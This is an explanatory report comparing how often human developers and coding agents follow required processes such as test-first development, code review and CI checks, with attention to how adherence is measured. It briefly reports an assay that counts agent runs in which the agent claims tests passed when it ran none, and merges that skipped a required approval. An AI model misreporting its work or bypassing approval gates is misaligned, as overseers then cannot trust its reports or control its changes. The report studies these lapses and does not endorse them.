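# Do human developers follow mandated engineering processes any better than coding agents?

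## What it means to follow a mandated process, and how it is measured

A mandated engineering process is a sequence of steps that a software team, employer or project requires of anyone who changes its code. Programmers keep the code in a repository, a shared store with a history of every saved change, or commit. The required steps take place between a programmer's first edit and the merge, when the change joins the code that everyone else builds on.

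Test-driven development (TDD) requires the programmer to first write a test, a small program that checks whether other code behaves as it should, then write the code that makes the test pass, then tidy the result. Baldassarre, Caivano and colleagues (2021), in *Studying Test-driven Development and its Retainment Over a Six-month Time Span*, report that advocates want each cycle to last only five or ten minutes. In code review, a second person examines a change before it is merged. The author usually submits the change as a pull request, which waits for approval. Under continuous integration (CI), a server builds the software and runs its tests on every proposed change. If the server also blocks the merge until the tests pass, the check is called a gate. Many teams add a linter, a program that scans code for style errors and likely bugs.

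Projects that accept work from outsiders publish contribution rules. Some are step-adding rules, which require something extra, such as running all the tests or disclosing help from AI. Others, such as a ban on AI-written changes, are restraint rules, which require the contributor to stop, decline or hand over to someone else.

Coding agents now work under such rules too. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that writes and executes code in a loop, through tools. The model takes one action, such as editing a file or running a command, reads the output and picks the next action, until it judges the task finished. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and limits. Teams describe their process to an agent in a context file, a text document with a name like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the harness loads at the start of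 each session. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) gathered 676 distinct versions of such files from 307 repositories, with a median length of 638 words. An agent may also find rules in the user's request or in a tool's description. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) notes that rules may also come from CONTRIBUTING.md, the file where many projects set out their rules for human contributors, so people and agents can work under the same written rule.

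### Required, instructed or merely claimed

An adherence figure means little unless we know what obliged the developers to take the step. Zazworka, Basili and Shull studied a fully mandatory process in *Tool Supported Detection and Judgment of Nonconformance in Process Execution*. Seven programmers on a two-year aerospace project had to put every component through testing and code review, and repeat both until no more defects turned up.

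By contrast, the 30 students whom Baldassarre and colleagues observed at the University of Bari used TDD because an experimenter told them to. They worked on practice exercises in a supervised laboratory and received a bonus on their course mark for taking part. Such a study shows more about what people can do when asked and watched than about what they do in ordinary work.

Some developers say they follow a practice but don't. Baldassarre and colleagues cite a long-term study of 594 open-source projects in which only 12% of the projects that claimed to use TDD did so. This doesn't show that anyone broke a rule, because a project can claim to use TDD without requiring it.

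These differences matter for any human baseline, which is the rate at which people follow a process under stated conditions, used for comparison with agents. An agent in a benchmark is more like the Bari students than the aerospace programmers because it gets an explicit instruction for one task and somebody records what it does.

### Three rates from one log

Adherence, which many studies call conformance or compliance, means doing a required step when it applies. Each occasion on which a rule applies is an opportunity, and an opportunity on which the worker does not do the step is a violation, whatever the reason. The basic measure follows:

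adherence rate = opportunities followed ÷ opportunities that applied

The following log is invented. A team has three rules: write a test before new code, get a review, and run the automatic checks. The first rule applies only to changes that add code.

| Change | Test first | Review | Checks | All steps done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New search function | missed | done | done | no |
| 2. New login function | missed | done | done | no |
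| 3. Corrected user manual | does not apply | missed | done | no |
| 4. New logo | does not apply | done | done | yes |
| 5. Updated licence text | does not apply | done | done | yes |

The team followed the rules at 9 of the 12 opportunities in the log, so the rate per opportunity is 75%. It followed the testing rule 0% of the time, the review rule 80% and the checking rule 100%, so the average across rules is 60%. Two of the five changes went through every step that applied to them, so the rate per task is 40%.

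All three figures are correct. The first depends mostly on the rules that apply often, so a team can score well while ignoring one that rarely applies. The second gives a rare rule the same weight as a common one. The third suits processes in which one missing step spoils the rest.

The blank cells, where a rule does not apply, also need care. If the log had counted them as "followed", the team's record on writing tests first would have risen from 0% to 60% with no change in anyone's behavior. Voria and colleagues met this problem when they generated small programs to check commits against context-file instructions. Of the programs they accepted, 62% returned "followed" for a commit that contained nothing relevant to the instruction. They therefore excluded every rule-commit pair in which the commit touched no file of the relevant type. Huang and colleagues likewise drop a rule from the denominator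 when a task provides no valid opportunity to judge it.

Hospitals face the same choice when they score whether patients received every recommended treatment. *Composite measures of quality of health care* (Kara, Valentin and colleagues, 2022) gives formulas for all three rates, which it calls overall percentage, indicator average and all-or-none. The first two are equal if every patient is eligible for every treatment, which in the invented log would mean that all three rules applied to all five changes. Only a quarter of the 145 medical studies reviewed in the paper gave a reason for their choice of measure.

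In research on agents, models can rank differently depending on whether a study counts the individual constraints they satisfy or the requests in which they satisfy every constraint. In *MTAC-IFBench*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models coding tasks that unfolded over several user requests, each with an average of about 13 constraints. The constraints covered naming and formatting as well as working steps. The models satisfied between 60.6% and 80.4% of the constraints, but they satisfied every constraint in a request only 1.1% to 12.7% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 satisfied more of the constraints than Gemini 3.1 Pro (78.6% against 71.0%), but it satisfied every constraint in a request less often (8.7% against 11.1%).

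Much of the gap between per-step and all-or-none rates is arithmetic. A worker who does each of 13 steps with 80% reliability, independently of the others, completes all 13 about 5.5% of the time. *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in tasks with about 33 checks each, where agents passed 80% to 86% of single checks but only 10% to 28% of whole tasks. Comparing an all-or-none rate for agents with a per-step rate for people would make the agents look far worse even if the two behaved identically.

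### Right order and real substance

The rates above treat every step as either done or not done. *Are Developers Complying with the Process* (Zazworka, Stapel and colleagues), from Victor Basili's research group at the University of Maryland, divides adherence into two layers. The syntactic layer covers which steps developers take and in what order, and the semantic layer covers how well they carry them out.

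Suppose a programmer has to write a function that adds sales tax to a price, and begins with a test that checks only whether the function returns a number. The order is right, but the test would pass even if the function returned zero for every price, so it is worthless as a check on the tax. Another programmer might write the function first and a thorough set of tests afterwards, which fails the syntactic layer but passes the semantic one.

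The group tested its method in a five-day university course in Hannover, where 14 students in two teams built working products. For each new class, a self-contained unit of Java code, the analysts compared when the class and its test entered the repository. A class that arrived before its test counted as a syntactic violation. For the semantic layer, the tests had to exercise at least 70% of the lines and 70% of the branches in the code. One team wrote the test first for 9 of 26 classes (34.6%) and the other for 14 of 21 (66.7%), or 48.9% overall.

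Even this simple rule produced false violations at first, because it required a test for every unit of Java code, including interfaces, which only list functions and contain nothing to test. The analysts had to remove those violations before the count was meaningful.

The coverage threshold is also a weak measure of test quality, since the worthless tax test may well run every line of the function. That test would score close to zero on the stricter measure Baldassarre and colleagues used, mutation testing. Their software planted small faults in each student's code, for example by changing a plus sign to a minus, and counted how many the student's own tests caught.

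Not every syntactic violation does damage. In the aerospace project, Zazworka and colleagues searched the repository for components changed after their final test and review. They found 24 at one date, inspected eight of them at random, and judged five risky because the late changes could alter what the program did. In the other three, the programmers had only edited comments or rewritten code without changing its behaviour. Zazworka and colleagues also list as a possible cause of such a violation that the programmers did test the component again but forgot to update the record.

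### What each instrument misses

Researchers measure adherence with four kinds of evidence, and which kind they use affects the result at least as much as the choice of denominator does.

The simplest way to measure whether people follow a process is to ask them. After the Hannover course, the students filled in an anonymous questionnaire about how often they had written the test first. None of the 14 answered "always", four answered "most of the time", eight "sometimes" and two "never". These answers roughly fit the repository figures, though "sometimes" can't be converted into a percentage. People can also misremember badly. *Developer Testing in The IDE* (Beller, Gousios and colleagues, 2019) recorded developers' activity in their code editors and found that they spent a quarter of their time on testing but believed they spent half. Wilson (2021), in a review also titled *Developer Testing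 in the IDE*, puts the sample at almost 2,500 engineers over two and a half years, so the finding was not limited to one team.

The message an agent writes at the end of a task is also a kind of self-report. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) checks that message against the agent's command log and counts, among other things, the runs in which the agent reports that tests passed when it ran none.

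Editor logs record what developers do, so researchers don't have to rely on memory. In Bari, a plug-in split each student's work into cycles and classified each cycle by the order of its steps. If the student created a test, edited the code and then saw the test pass, the cycle counted as test-first. If the student began with the code and added the test later, it counted as test-last. The researchers then divided the number of test-first cycles by the total number of cycles. This ratio only approximates adherence, because the total includes cycles spent tidying code. TDD prescribes tidying, so a student who follows it faithfully can score below 100%. The plug-in would also count the worthless tax test as test-first. Editor logs miss whatever happens outside the editor, including most of code review.

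Repository traces cover far more projects and can be collected without disturbing anyone, but they show only what developers committed and when. A student in Hannover who wrote the code before the test and committed both together looked the same as one who wrote the test first, so true adherence may have been lower than 48.9%. Other steps leave no trace. Voria and colleagues give the example of "run the linter", a clear and concrete instruction that results in the same files whether or not the agent obeys it. Between a quarter and a half of otherwise clear instructions have this problem. Zazworka and colleagues therefore use repositories to detect violations and warn that finding none does not prove that the developers followed the process.

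Uncertain authorship also weakens comparisons between people and agents. Many studies identify an agent's commits by a line that names it as co-author. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) found about a quarter more agent-assisted commits by also checking pull requests, so a collection of supposedly human commits may contain a good deal of agents' work.

The fullest evidence is the trajectory, the complete record of what an agent read, wrote and ran during a task. Ding and colleagues obtain it by routing all traffic between harness and model through a logging program. This solves the linter problem. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), the logs show, as the finished code alone could not, that Claude Sonnet 4.6 in every trial ran the demonstration program it had built, while GPT-5 did so in 53% of trials and Gemini Flash in none.

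Someone still has to interpret the record, and often that is another model. Ding and colleagues had three models judge the same runs of Claude Opus 4.5, and its all-or-none score ranged from 25.9% to 31.3%. A trajectory also doesn't show whether the rule made any difference, since an agent may have done the required thing anyway. Huang and colleagues reran tasks without the rules to learn what agents do by default, and supplemented those runs with their own judgement. All 12 models scored lower on rules that went against the defaults than on the full set, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. The same uncertainty applies to people who write tests first out of habit.

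No record of people's work is as complete as an agent's trajectory. Zazworka and colleagues consider the nearest equivalents, recording programmers' screens and observing them in a laboratory through a one-way mirror. Screen recordings are laborious to analyse and raise privacy problems. A laboratory is expensive, and people can behave differently because they are being watched (the Hawthorne effect). Feedback can also change behaviour. After the Hannover organisers raised the violations with the students halfway through, the weaker team went from writing one class out of seven test-first to three out of five, though the numbers are too small to prove much.

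When a programmer skips the linter on a private machine, there is usually no evidence, whereas an agent's complete log shows the omission. A study that takes its agent figures from trajectories and its human figures from repositories therefore counts lapses by agents that would go undetected in people. A fair comparison has to measure both the same way, even if that means giving up the better record of the agents.

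## How often developers write tests first when they are supposed to

Test-driven development (TDD) is a good starting point for a human baseline because researchers have logged both programmers working on their own projects, who could test as they liked, and programmers who had just learned TDD and were told to use it.

### Developers left to themselves

In *When, How, and Why Developers (Do Not) Test in Their IDEs* (2015), Beller, Gousios and colleagues recorded the work of 416 programmers for about five months. The volunteers installed a plug-in called WatchDog in their integrated development environments (IDEs), which are code editors that include tools for building and testing software. The group's larger study, *Developer Testing in The IDE*, followed 2,443 programmers in 118 countries for two and a half years and captured about 161 years of working time across four IDEs.

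The volunteers worked on company, open-source and private projects. The researchers promoted WatchDog to people interested in testing, so its users probably care more about tests than most programmers do.

WatchDog noted when a programmer typed in a test, typed in production code (the code that makes up the product itself) or ran the tests. The researchers put these events in order and searched each working session for the following sequence:

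1. The tests pass.
2. The programmer edits a test.
3. The test fails.
4. The programmer edits the production code.
5. The test passes.

The failure in step 3 matters because it shows that the test can distinguish a missing feature from a finished one. But the researchers found this strict pattern hard to follow. A test of a function that doesn't exist yet usually won't compile, so the programmer has to create at least an empty function before running the test. Programmers also skip a test run when they already know the result. The researchers' more lenient pattern therefore let a cycle begin with the edit to the test, and allowed some changes to the production code before the failure. They also counted tidying the code as part of TDD, and recognised it as edits followed by passing tests.

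Few developers practised TDD by either definition.

| | 2015 study | Larger study |
|---|---|---|
| Developers observed | 416 | 2,443 |
| Developers with any strict TDD | 10 (2%) | 43 (under 2%) |
| Developers with any lenient TDD | 33 (8%) | 136 (6%) |
| Sessions with strict TDD, out of those with a test run | 4% | 2% |
| Projects with no sign of work on tests | 57% | 57% |
| Time spent on tests, as logged | 25% | 28% |
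| Time spent on tests, as developers estimated | 48% | 49% |

The figures for developers include anyone whose log contained a match for TDD, and most of those people rarely used it. Of the 43 strict practitioners in the larger study, 35 used TDD in less than 5% of their logged activity and only one in more than 20%. The most frequent user had one session in which 69% of the activity followed TDD, but most of that person's other sessions contained none. In June 2017, the second-highest score among all WatchDog users came from a YouTube channel that demonstrates TDD, where 37% of changes followed it.

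However, a tenth of the volunteers supplied 80% of the data, and many contributed too little to show much. When Beller and colleagues randomly sampled 88 sessions from each of the 181 most active developers, 6% showed some strict TDD and 22% some lenient TDD. These are probably the fairest figures for programmers who choose their own way of working.

Even these figures may overstate how closely developers followed TDD. Refactoring made up 69% of the TDD activity of the 43 strict practitioners, and the pattern used to detect it consists only of edits and passing tests. It would probably also match a programmer who added a feature without writing a test, as long as the old tests still passed.

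More than half of the projects in both studies showed no sign that the developer had opened, edited or run a test. In the larger study, programmers whose projects had runnable tests ran one in 8% of their sessions. The software may still have been tested in other ways. WatchDog missed any tests that programmers ran outside the editor, and the developers of Eclipse, one of the editors in the study, send some changes to a server for testing because the tests would make their own machines unusable for a while.

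The gap between estimated and actual testing time may also be inaccurate, because volunteers gave their estimates by moving a slider that started at 50%, and the average answer was 49%. The researchers made everyone move the slider before continuing, but the starting point may still have influenced the answers. The logged figure is more reliable, since the sample of active developers gave nearly the same result (26%).

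### Projects that claim to use TDD

Volunteers also reported whether their projects used TDD. The researchers confirmed TDD use from the logs for 12 of the 93 projects whose volunteers claimed it in the 2015 study (13%), and for 47 of 574 in the larger study (8%). Baldassarre and colleagues cite a figure of 12%, which appears in the larger study's discussion but doesn't match the counts in its results. The 594 projects they mention are those with runnable tests, and not all of them were open source.

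Some of these claims may have been true. Each log covered only one developer, so a colleague might have written the tests, and a short log could have missed TDD. The larger study made a similar check for tests written with JUnit, a common Java testing tool. Logs showed JUnit tests in only 43% of the projects whose developers said they had them, but in 73% of such projects in the sample of active developers. Longer logs would probably have confirmed more of the TDD claims too, but they seem unlikely to have raised the 8% to a majority.

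Repository evidence also suggests that developers rarely write tests first. Beller and colleagues report that Borle and co-workers examined more than 250,000 GitHub repositories and could classify only 3.7% as using TDD. Beller and colleagues also cite two repository studies that found programmers tend to write production code for a long stretch before switching to tests. The 3.7% figure is a rough estimate because of the limits of repository evidence.

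None of these figures is a violation rate, because the researchers did not report whether anyone required TDD.

### How a log becomes a score

To study people who have instructions to use TDD, researchers need a score for each person. The plug-in used in Bari, called Besouro, ends a cycle whenever the tests pass. Baldassarre and colleagues call the share of test-first cycles the sequencing score:

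sequencing = (test-first cycles ÷ all cycles) × 100

The following log is invented, but the classifications follow the plug-in's rules. A programmer is working on the prices in an online shop.

| Cycle | What the programmer did, in order | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Created a test for sales tax, edited the code, saw the test fail, edited the code again, saw it pass | Test-first |
| 2 | Removed repeated lines from the tax code, saw the tests pass | Refactoring |
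| 3 | Wrote a discount function, created a test for it, edited the test, saw it pass | Test-last |
| 4 | Created another test for sales tax, saw it pass at once | Test addition |
| 5 | Added a shipping function without a test, saw the old tests pass | Production |

Refactoring means tidying code without changing what it does. The plug-in recognised it in cycle 2 because the number of statements fell. In cycle 5 the code grew and no new test appeared, so the cycle counted as production.

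One cycle in five was test-first, so the sequencing score is 20%. But the total includes the tidying in cycle 2 and the extra test for existing code in cycle 4. The programmer added new behaviour only in cycles 1, 3 and 5, and wrote the test first in one of them, so adherence was 33% when counting only those cycles.

Even cycle 1 would not have matched the strict pattern from the WatchDog studies, because the programmer edited the code before seeing the test fail.

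The plug-in also makes mistakes. *Towards an Operationalization of Test-driven Development Skills* (Fucci, Juristo and colleagues, 2015) cites a check of the plug-in's rules on the work of 28 developers, where the automatic classification was right 85% to 90% of the time.

### People told to write tests first

Fucci and colleagues trained professional programmers in TDD at a security company and a games company. None had used it in their daily work, though eight had attended some earlier training. After a week of exercises, they spent four hours adding three features to an existing program of about 1,000 lines, with instructions to use TDD. The program came with only one broad test, which the researchers considered typical of real projects. Of the 43 people recruited, 30 produced usable data. Most of the other data was lost because the plug-in failed to save its log.

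The researchers calculated the share of each participant's work episodes that complied with TDD. The average was 66% and the median 74.5%, but individual scores ranged from 0% to 100%. A quarter of the participants scored 46% or less, and about 13% seem to have given up on TDD.

A participant could get a perfect adherence score after applying the rule to only a small amount of work. One participant with 100% adherence spent the whole session on a single feature, while the others worked on six parts of the task on average.

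The 30 students in Baldassarre and colleagues' experiment scored much lower. On average, 28% of their cycles were test-first, and the median was 19%. They had attended three training sessions and done homework on TDD before using it on small programming exercises.

The two studies used the same plug-in but different formulas, which probably explains part of the difference. In Fucci and colleagues' example, a compliant episode can end with refactoring, whereas refactoring lowers the sequencing score. In Bari, another 23% of cycles were refactoring. Adding them would bring the students to about 51%, still below the professionals. The professionals also had a full week of practice and a different kind of task, so the remaining gap can't be attributed to their professional status.

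The Bari experiment also tested whether people keep up TDD after learning it. The students used it in December 2016 and again in May 2017, and took no course that used TDD in between. Their average sequencing score fell from 28% to 22%, but chance could easily produce a change of that size, and the median stayed at 19%. Their typical cycle shortened from about four minutes to two and a half, which is closer to what TDD's advocates want.

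Baldassarre and colleagues conclude that novices retain TDD, though the level the students retained seems modest, since most of their cycles weren't test-first in either session. The experiment could also have missed a real decline, because it had only 30 students and their scores varied widely. An earlier report on the same students, *A Longitudinal Cohort Study on the Retainment of Test-Driven Development* (Fucci, Romano and colleagues, 2018), notes that the researchers did not control whether anyone practised TDD privately between the sessions.

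Another study found much higher adherence. Latorre gave 30 professionals a tutorial on TDD and followed them for a month while they built a simple but realistic system. According to Baldassarre and colleagues, they followed the TDD cycle between 80% and 90% of the time once they had practised. Senior developers reached that level after a few cycles, while others needed longer. Six months later, three of the developers returned to add a feature and still followed the process well, though three people are too few to be conclusive. Latorre's developers already knew Java and how to write tests. Two-thirds of the professionals in Fucci and colleagues' study described themselves as novices in Java or said they had no skill in it, so many of them were learning the language and the process together.

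### What people skip

The scores don't explain why people stray from the process. Romano, Fucci and colleagues investigated this in *Results from an Ethnographically-informed Study in the Context of Test Driven Development*. A researcher sat with seven pairs of students and three pairs of professionals, for about three hours per pair, while they added a feature to an existing Java program. All had recently taken a course that covered TDD.

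Refactoring was the most neglected step. Many pairs considered a cycle finished as soon as the tests passed, and put off refactoring until the next piece of work required it. One programmer said, "If I refactor it now it is going to take forever." The programmer's partner feared that changing the code would break it.

The pairs also disliked writing the test first. They found it hard to specify the correct result for code that did not exist, so they discussed how to build the feature and then wrote the test to fit the plan. They often went on to write more code than the test covered, and never went back to update the test. They followed the process less closely with each part of the feature.

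The plug-in's log shows only some of this. It classified 22 of the pairs' 84 activities (26%) as test-first and another 23 as refactoring. The refactoring count looks healthy because it leaves out timing. The pairs did most of their refactoring in bulk after several cycles, but TDD calls for a little in each one.

The share of test-first work also depends on whether it is measured by number of activities or by time. Test-first activities made up 26% of all activities but 47% of the logged time, because they lasted 30 minutes on average, several times longer than TDD's advocates recommend. A pair that spends half an hour on one test and a large block of code has written the test first, but has lost most of the quick feedback that the short cycle is meant to provide.

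In the WatchDog studies, by contrast, refactoring made up most of the TDD activity. Beller and colleagues suggest that programmers can skip refactoring in a short exercise but not in a project they have to maintain. That is plausible, although their broad definition of refactoring could also explain some of the difference.

### Whether experience helps

People with years of TDD experience seem to follow it more closely. *The effect of experience on the test-driven development process* (Müller and Höfer, 2007) compared 11 computer science students with seven professionals who had used TDD for 3.4 years on average. Fucci and colleagues report that the professionals adhered to TDD significantly more than the students did. However, all the students worked in a laboratory but only two of the professionals did, so the groups differed in setting as well as experience. The professionals may also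 have been people who liked TDD enough to keep using it.

General programming skill seems to matter less. In Fucci and colleagues' study, professionals who rated their Java and testing skills higher had slightly lower TDD scores, though the relationship was too weak to rule out chance. In Romano and colleagues' study, the plug-in counted 27% of the students' activities and 26% of the professionals' as test-first. The professionals worked in shorter steps, averaging 17 minutes per test-first activity compared with the students' 41.

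So "professional" is too vague a label for a human baseline, because a programmer with ten years on the job but only one week of TDD may follow TDD no better than a student.

### What is missing: a real employer's rule

Few studies observe developers under a real employer's mandate, and none of the TDD rates above comes from such a study. Fucci and colleagues studied professionals in their own companies' offices, but the researchers gave the instruction to use TDD, it applied to one exercise, and nobody's job depended on following it. The mandatory process in the aerospace project did not cover writing tests first.

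Two long studies of working teams come closer, though both mainly examined how TDD affected the team rather than how often developers followed it. Baldassarre and colleagues describe one at Nokia Siemens Networks, where researchers spent three years observing and interviewing eight people who used TDD. Fucci, Romano and colleagues mention another that covered five years of TDD at IBM. The Nokia Siemens team found TDD unsuitable for quick experiments and for bugs that were hard to reproduce. An employer who required TDD would have to decide whether to exempt such work, and the adherence rate would depend on that decision.

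Without studies of this kind, nobody knows how often employees break a rule to write tests first. Adherence might be higher under a standing rule than in a workshop, since Latorre's developers improved with practice and colleagues can object when someone skips a step. It might also be lower, since the pairs in Romano and colleagues' study lapsed within three hours even with an observer beside them, and developers doing ordinary work have deadlines and no observer.

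The best available comparison for coding agents is therefore with people who were told to write tests first on a particular task and whose work was logged. Their adherence ranges from about 20% to 90%, depending on the people, their training and the formula used to calculate it. An agent that wrote the test first half of the time would have higher adherence than the students in Bari and much lower adherence than Latorre's professionals. The WatchDog users, of whom 2% showed any strict TDD, are a poor comparison because they were free to work as they liked.

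The table below separates the conditions. The measures also differ between rows, so a higher percentage doesn't always mean better adherence.

| Condition | Who | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to use TDD | 30 professionals after a week's training (Fucci and colleagues) | Episodes that complied with TDD | Mean 66%, median 74.5% |
| Told to use TDD | 30 professionals over a month (Latorre, reported by Baldassarre and colleagues) | Time spent following the TDD cycle, after practice | 80–90% |
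| Told to use TDD | 30 students soon after training (Baldassarre and colleagues) | Test-first cycles | Mean 28%, median 19% |
| Told to use TDD | The same students five months later | Test-first cycles | Mean 22%, median 19% |
| Told to use TDD | 10 pairs of students or professionals (Romano and colleagues) | Test-first activities | 26% of activities, 47% of time |
| Told to use TDD | 14 students in Hannover (Zazworka and colleagues) | Classes whose test did not arrive after the code | 49% |
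| Claims to use TDD | 93 projects (Beller and colleagues, 2015) | Projects whose logs showed TDD | 13% |
| Claims to use TDD | 574 projects (Beller and colleagues, 2019) | Projects whose logs showed TDD | 8% |
| No known mandate | 2,443 developers (Beller and colleagues, 2019) | Developers with any TDD in their logs | Under 2% strict, 6% lenient |
| No known mandate | The 181 most active of those developers | Developers with any TDD in their logs | 6% strict, 22% lenient |
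| No known mandate | Over 250,000 repositories (Borle and co-workers, reported by Beller and colleagues, 2019) | Repositories classified as using TDD | 3.7% |
| Employer requires TDD | Employees in ordinary work | Not measured in any of these studies | Unknown |

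## How often developers skip code review, checks and contribution rules

Code review and automatic checks, unlike test-driven development, usually leave a record on a shared server, so researchers can examine thousands of projects at once. But the record rarely shows whether a missing step broke a rule or the project had no such rule.

### Written guidelines and actual practice

In *Do as I Do, Not as I Say*, Elazhary, Storey and colleagues (2019) compared projects' guidelines with what the projects did in practice. They started with the 100 GitHub projects that had the most contributors among those that were active, accepted pull requests and used continuous integration (CI). They dropped 28 whose guidelines were very short or only linked to another site, and could retrieve activity data for 53 of the remaining 72.

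The researchers labelled every statement in each project's CONTRIBUTING.md file by topic, or used the README file if there was none. They then collected four weeks of GitHub events, such as opening a pull request, commenting on it or uploading a commit. They linked a commit to a pull request if developers had mentioned the pull request in connection with it. A program called Disco turned these chains of events into a process map for each project, a diagram of the routes that contributions took. A project diverged from its guidelines if, for example, it told contributors to open pull requests but the map showed commits going straight into the master branch, the main version of the code.

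About 68% of the 53 projects said their process was to submit pull requests. Yet 52 of the 53 had commits on the master branch that the researchers could not link to any pull request. These made up an average of 93% of a project's commits, with a median of 99%.

The paper's abstract reports that about 68% of the projects diverged significantly from the expected process. The researchers set no threshold for "significantly". The 68% figure seems to be the share of projects that prescribed pull requests, nearly all of which also had direct commits. It counts projects, so a project with a single direct commit counts the same as one that ignores its guidelines every day.

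The 93% looks more like a violation rate, but it is probably too high. It covers all 53 projects, including those that never asked for pull requests. It also depends on developers mentioning the link between a commit and its pull request. They seldom did, although 14 of the 72 projects explicitly asked contributors to link related items. Some of the "direct" commits may therefore have gone through a pull request that nobody mentioned.

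About half of the projects reopened closed issues (bug reports and feature requests) and 68% reopened closed pull requests, but no guideline explained when to do either.

Outdated guidelines could explain some of the divergence, because a developer who departs from the written process may be following a newer, unwritten one. *When CONTRIBUTING Files Fall Short* (Zheng, Zhou and Tan, 2026) cites an analysis in which 52% of projects gave no guidance on at least three of six topics that newcomers need. It cites another in which most of more than 3,000 GitHub projects had, at some point, documentation with outdated references to the code.

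The guidelines may also apply mainly to outside contributors. Elazhary and colleagues assumed they applied to core developers too, but acknowledged that this isn't always true.

### Code that only its author has examined

Developers can sometimes merge their own pull requests without anyone else looking at them. Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, measured code review in packages, which are reusable pieces of software that other programs rely on. They took the ten latest updates of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four public registries. Their program, Depdive, traced each changed line to the commit that introduced it and searched GitHub for signs that a second person had been involved. An update's review coverage was the percentage of its changed lines that came from reviewed commits.

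Across 24,610 updates, median coverage was 27%. Coverage was full in 11% of updates and zero in 36.5%. Only 9% of packages had full coverage in every update studied.

Depdive used a generous definition of review. It counted a commit as reviewed if one account opened the pull request and another merged it, or if its author and the person who committed it had different accounts. About 40% of the commits it counted as reviewed qualified in one of these ways and had no review recorded in GitHub's review tool. But Depdive also missed some reviews that took place elsewhere. Seven package maintainers pointed this out when the researchers asked them to check the results.

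The maintainers of most of these packages probably didn't break their own rules. Of the 96 maintainers who answered the survey, 12.5% said they always required review, 42% said they often did, and 28% said they rarely or never did. Eight objected that they had nobody to review their work because they were the only maintainer. Their unreviewed commits shouldn't count as violations.

Review coverage tended to be either very high or very low. Imtiaz and Williams suggest that in many packages the maintainers reviewed changes from outsiders but not one another's. If core developers ask outsiders for pull requests but commit directly themselves, that would also explain much of what Elazhary and colleagues saw.

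Even projects that reviewed most of their code skipped some commits. About 10% of the updates were larger than the median and had review coverage above 90% but below 100%. The unreviewed commits often changed only documentation or settings, or copied a fix that somebody had already reviewed on another branch.

Fifteen maintainers objected to the researchers counting the unreviewed commits in their updates, saying that these commits had not touched the program's source code. But one of the files they wanted to exempt lists the other packages that a program needs, and attackers have used such lists to bring in malicious code.

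### When review is built into the tools

Coverage can be much higher in projects that use a dedicated review tool. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) studied projects that use Gerrit, which a team can set up to merge a change only after it has the required approvals. They linked reviews to 98% of the 10,163 commits in one release of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and to 96% of commits in the next release. The figure was 98% for ITK, an image-analysis toolkit, but only 39% for VTK, a graphics toolkit.

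These figures don't represent open-source software in general, because the researchers looked for projects that had invested seriously in review. They dropped Android and LibreOffice after linking only 2% and 14% of changes to reviews. Each link depended on an identifier in the commit message, so a change without a link may still have been reviewed, which makes the high figures more informative than the low ones.

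The review rate also depends on whether it is measured by commit or by component (a directory of code). In ITK, 98% of commits had a review, but only 57% of the 218 components had every change reviewed. A single unreviewed commit can touch many components. In the first Qt release, 90% of components had every change reviewed.

In nine Qt components that handle serial ports, no more than 10% of changes had a review. Developers had started these components before Qt adopted Gerrit and had written many of the basic features in an experimental area with looser review policies.

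Google has a stricter system. It requires review for every change to its main code base, where more than 25,000 developers make over 20,000 changes each working day (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, *Modern Code Review*, 2018). By Google's own account, the default requirement is for one reviewer to agree that the change "looks good to me" (LGTM).

Sadowski and colleagues didn't measure how often developers at Google get around the code review rule. Their 9 million logged changes include only those that had a reviewer, and they don't report how many changes they left out for lack of one. They also write that a developer "typically" needs an approval, which suggests that there are exceptions. The study does show that a company can make review routine on a very large scale.

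Google has also made review quick. The median change was 24 lines long and completed review in under four hours, compared with roughly 15 to 24 hours in studies of other companies' projects. Developers probably have less reason to avoid a review that takes a few hours than one that holds up their work for a day.

Other companies enforce review less strictly. Sadowski and colleagues report that Microsoft's review tool let developers submit changes without approval, but they give no figure for how often this happened. Even when a tool requires approval, some people may be able to bypass it. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) reports that most early merges at a startup that relied heavily on coding agents skipped the required approval, at a time when administrators could still bypass it.

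Lemos and co-workers measured how often teams broke the required process at a software company with more than 2,000 projects. In 25.2% of the cases they examined, the team skipped the whole planning stage and went straight to development (cited in Doğan and Tüzün, 2022, *Towards a taxonomy of code review smells*). This is one of the few violation rates for ordinary employees under a formal company process, though it covers planning rather than review.

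### Approving without really reviewing

Developers can also technically satisfy a review rule by approving a change they have barely read. Programmers call this an LGTM review or a rubber stamp.

Doğan and Tüzün compiled a list of seven bad review habits from research papers, practitioners' articles and a survey of 32 experienced developers. They then looked for these habits in 226,292 reviews from eight open-source projects, including Qt, TensorFlow and Visual Studio Code. They found at least one of the habits in 72.2% of the reviews.

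The list includes missing reviews and LGTM approvals, but also very large changes, missing background information and reviews that stall, so this figure doesn't measure how often reviewers rubber-stamp changes. The author of a change, rather than the reviewer, is usually to blame for its size, and a slow review may still be careful.

Chouchen, Ouni and colleagues, in *Anti-patterns in Modern Code Review*, came closer to measuring superficial review by reading the discussions. Three people inspected each of 100 randomly sampled reviews from OpenStack, a large cloud-computing project. They judged 14 to be shallow, for example because the comments were mainly about style or were slight for such a complex change. They found low participation in 32, a category that included changes with no other reviewer or only a few short comments, but also changes that waited a long time for a response.

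The 14% figure is the most direct estimate of superficial review in these studies, but it comes from one group of projects. Because the sample was only 100 reviews, the true share in OpenStack could plausibly be between about 8% and 22%. The inspectors agreed well on which reviews were superficial, though they had to judge for themselves how much comment a change deserved.

Larger studies need signs that a program can count. McIntosh and colleagues used three:

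- Nobody except the author approved the change.
- The approval came faster than a reviewer could read at 200 lines per hour.
- No other team member commented.

Under the second test, a 400-line change should take at least two hours to review, so an approval within one hour of the upload counts as hasty. But a reviewer who opens the same change the next morning and approves it in five minutes passes, because review time is counted from the upload. The test therefore misses many hasty reviews. McIntosh and colleagues used all three signs to study defects, not to estimate how common superficial review is.

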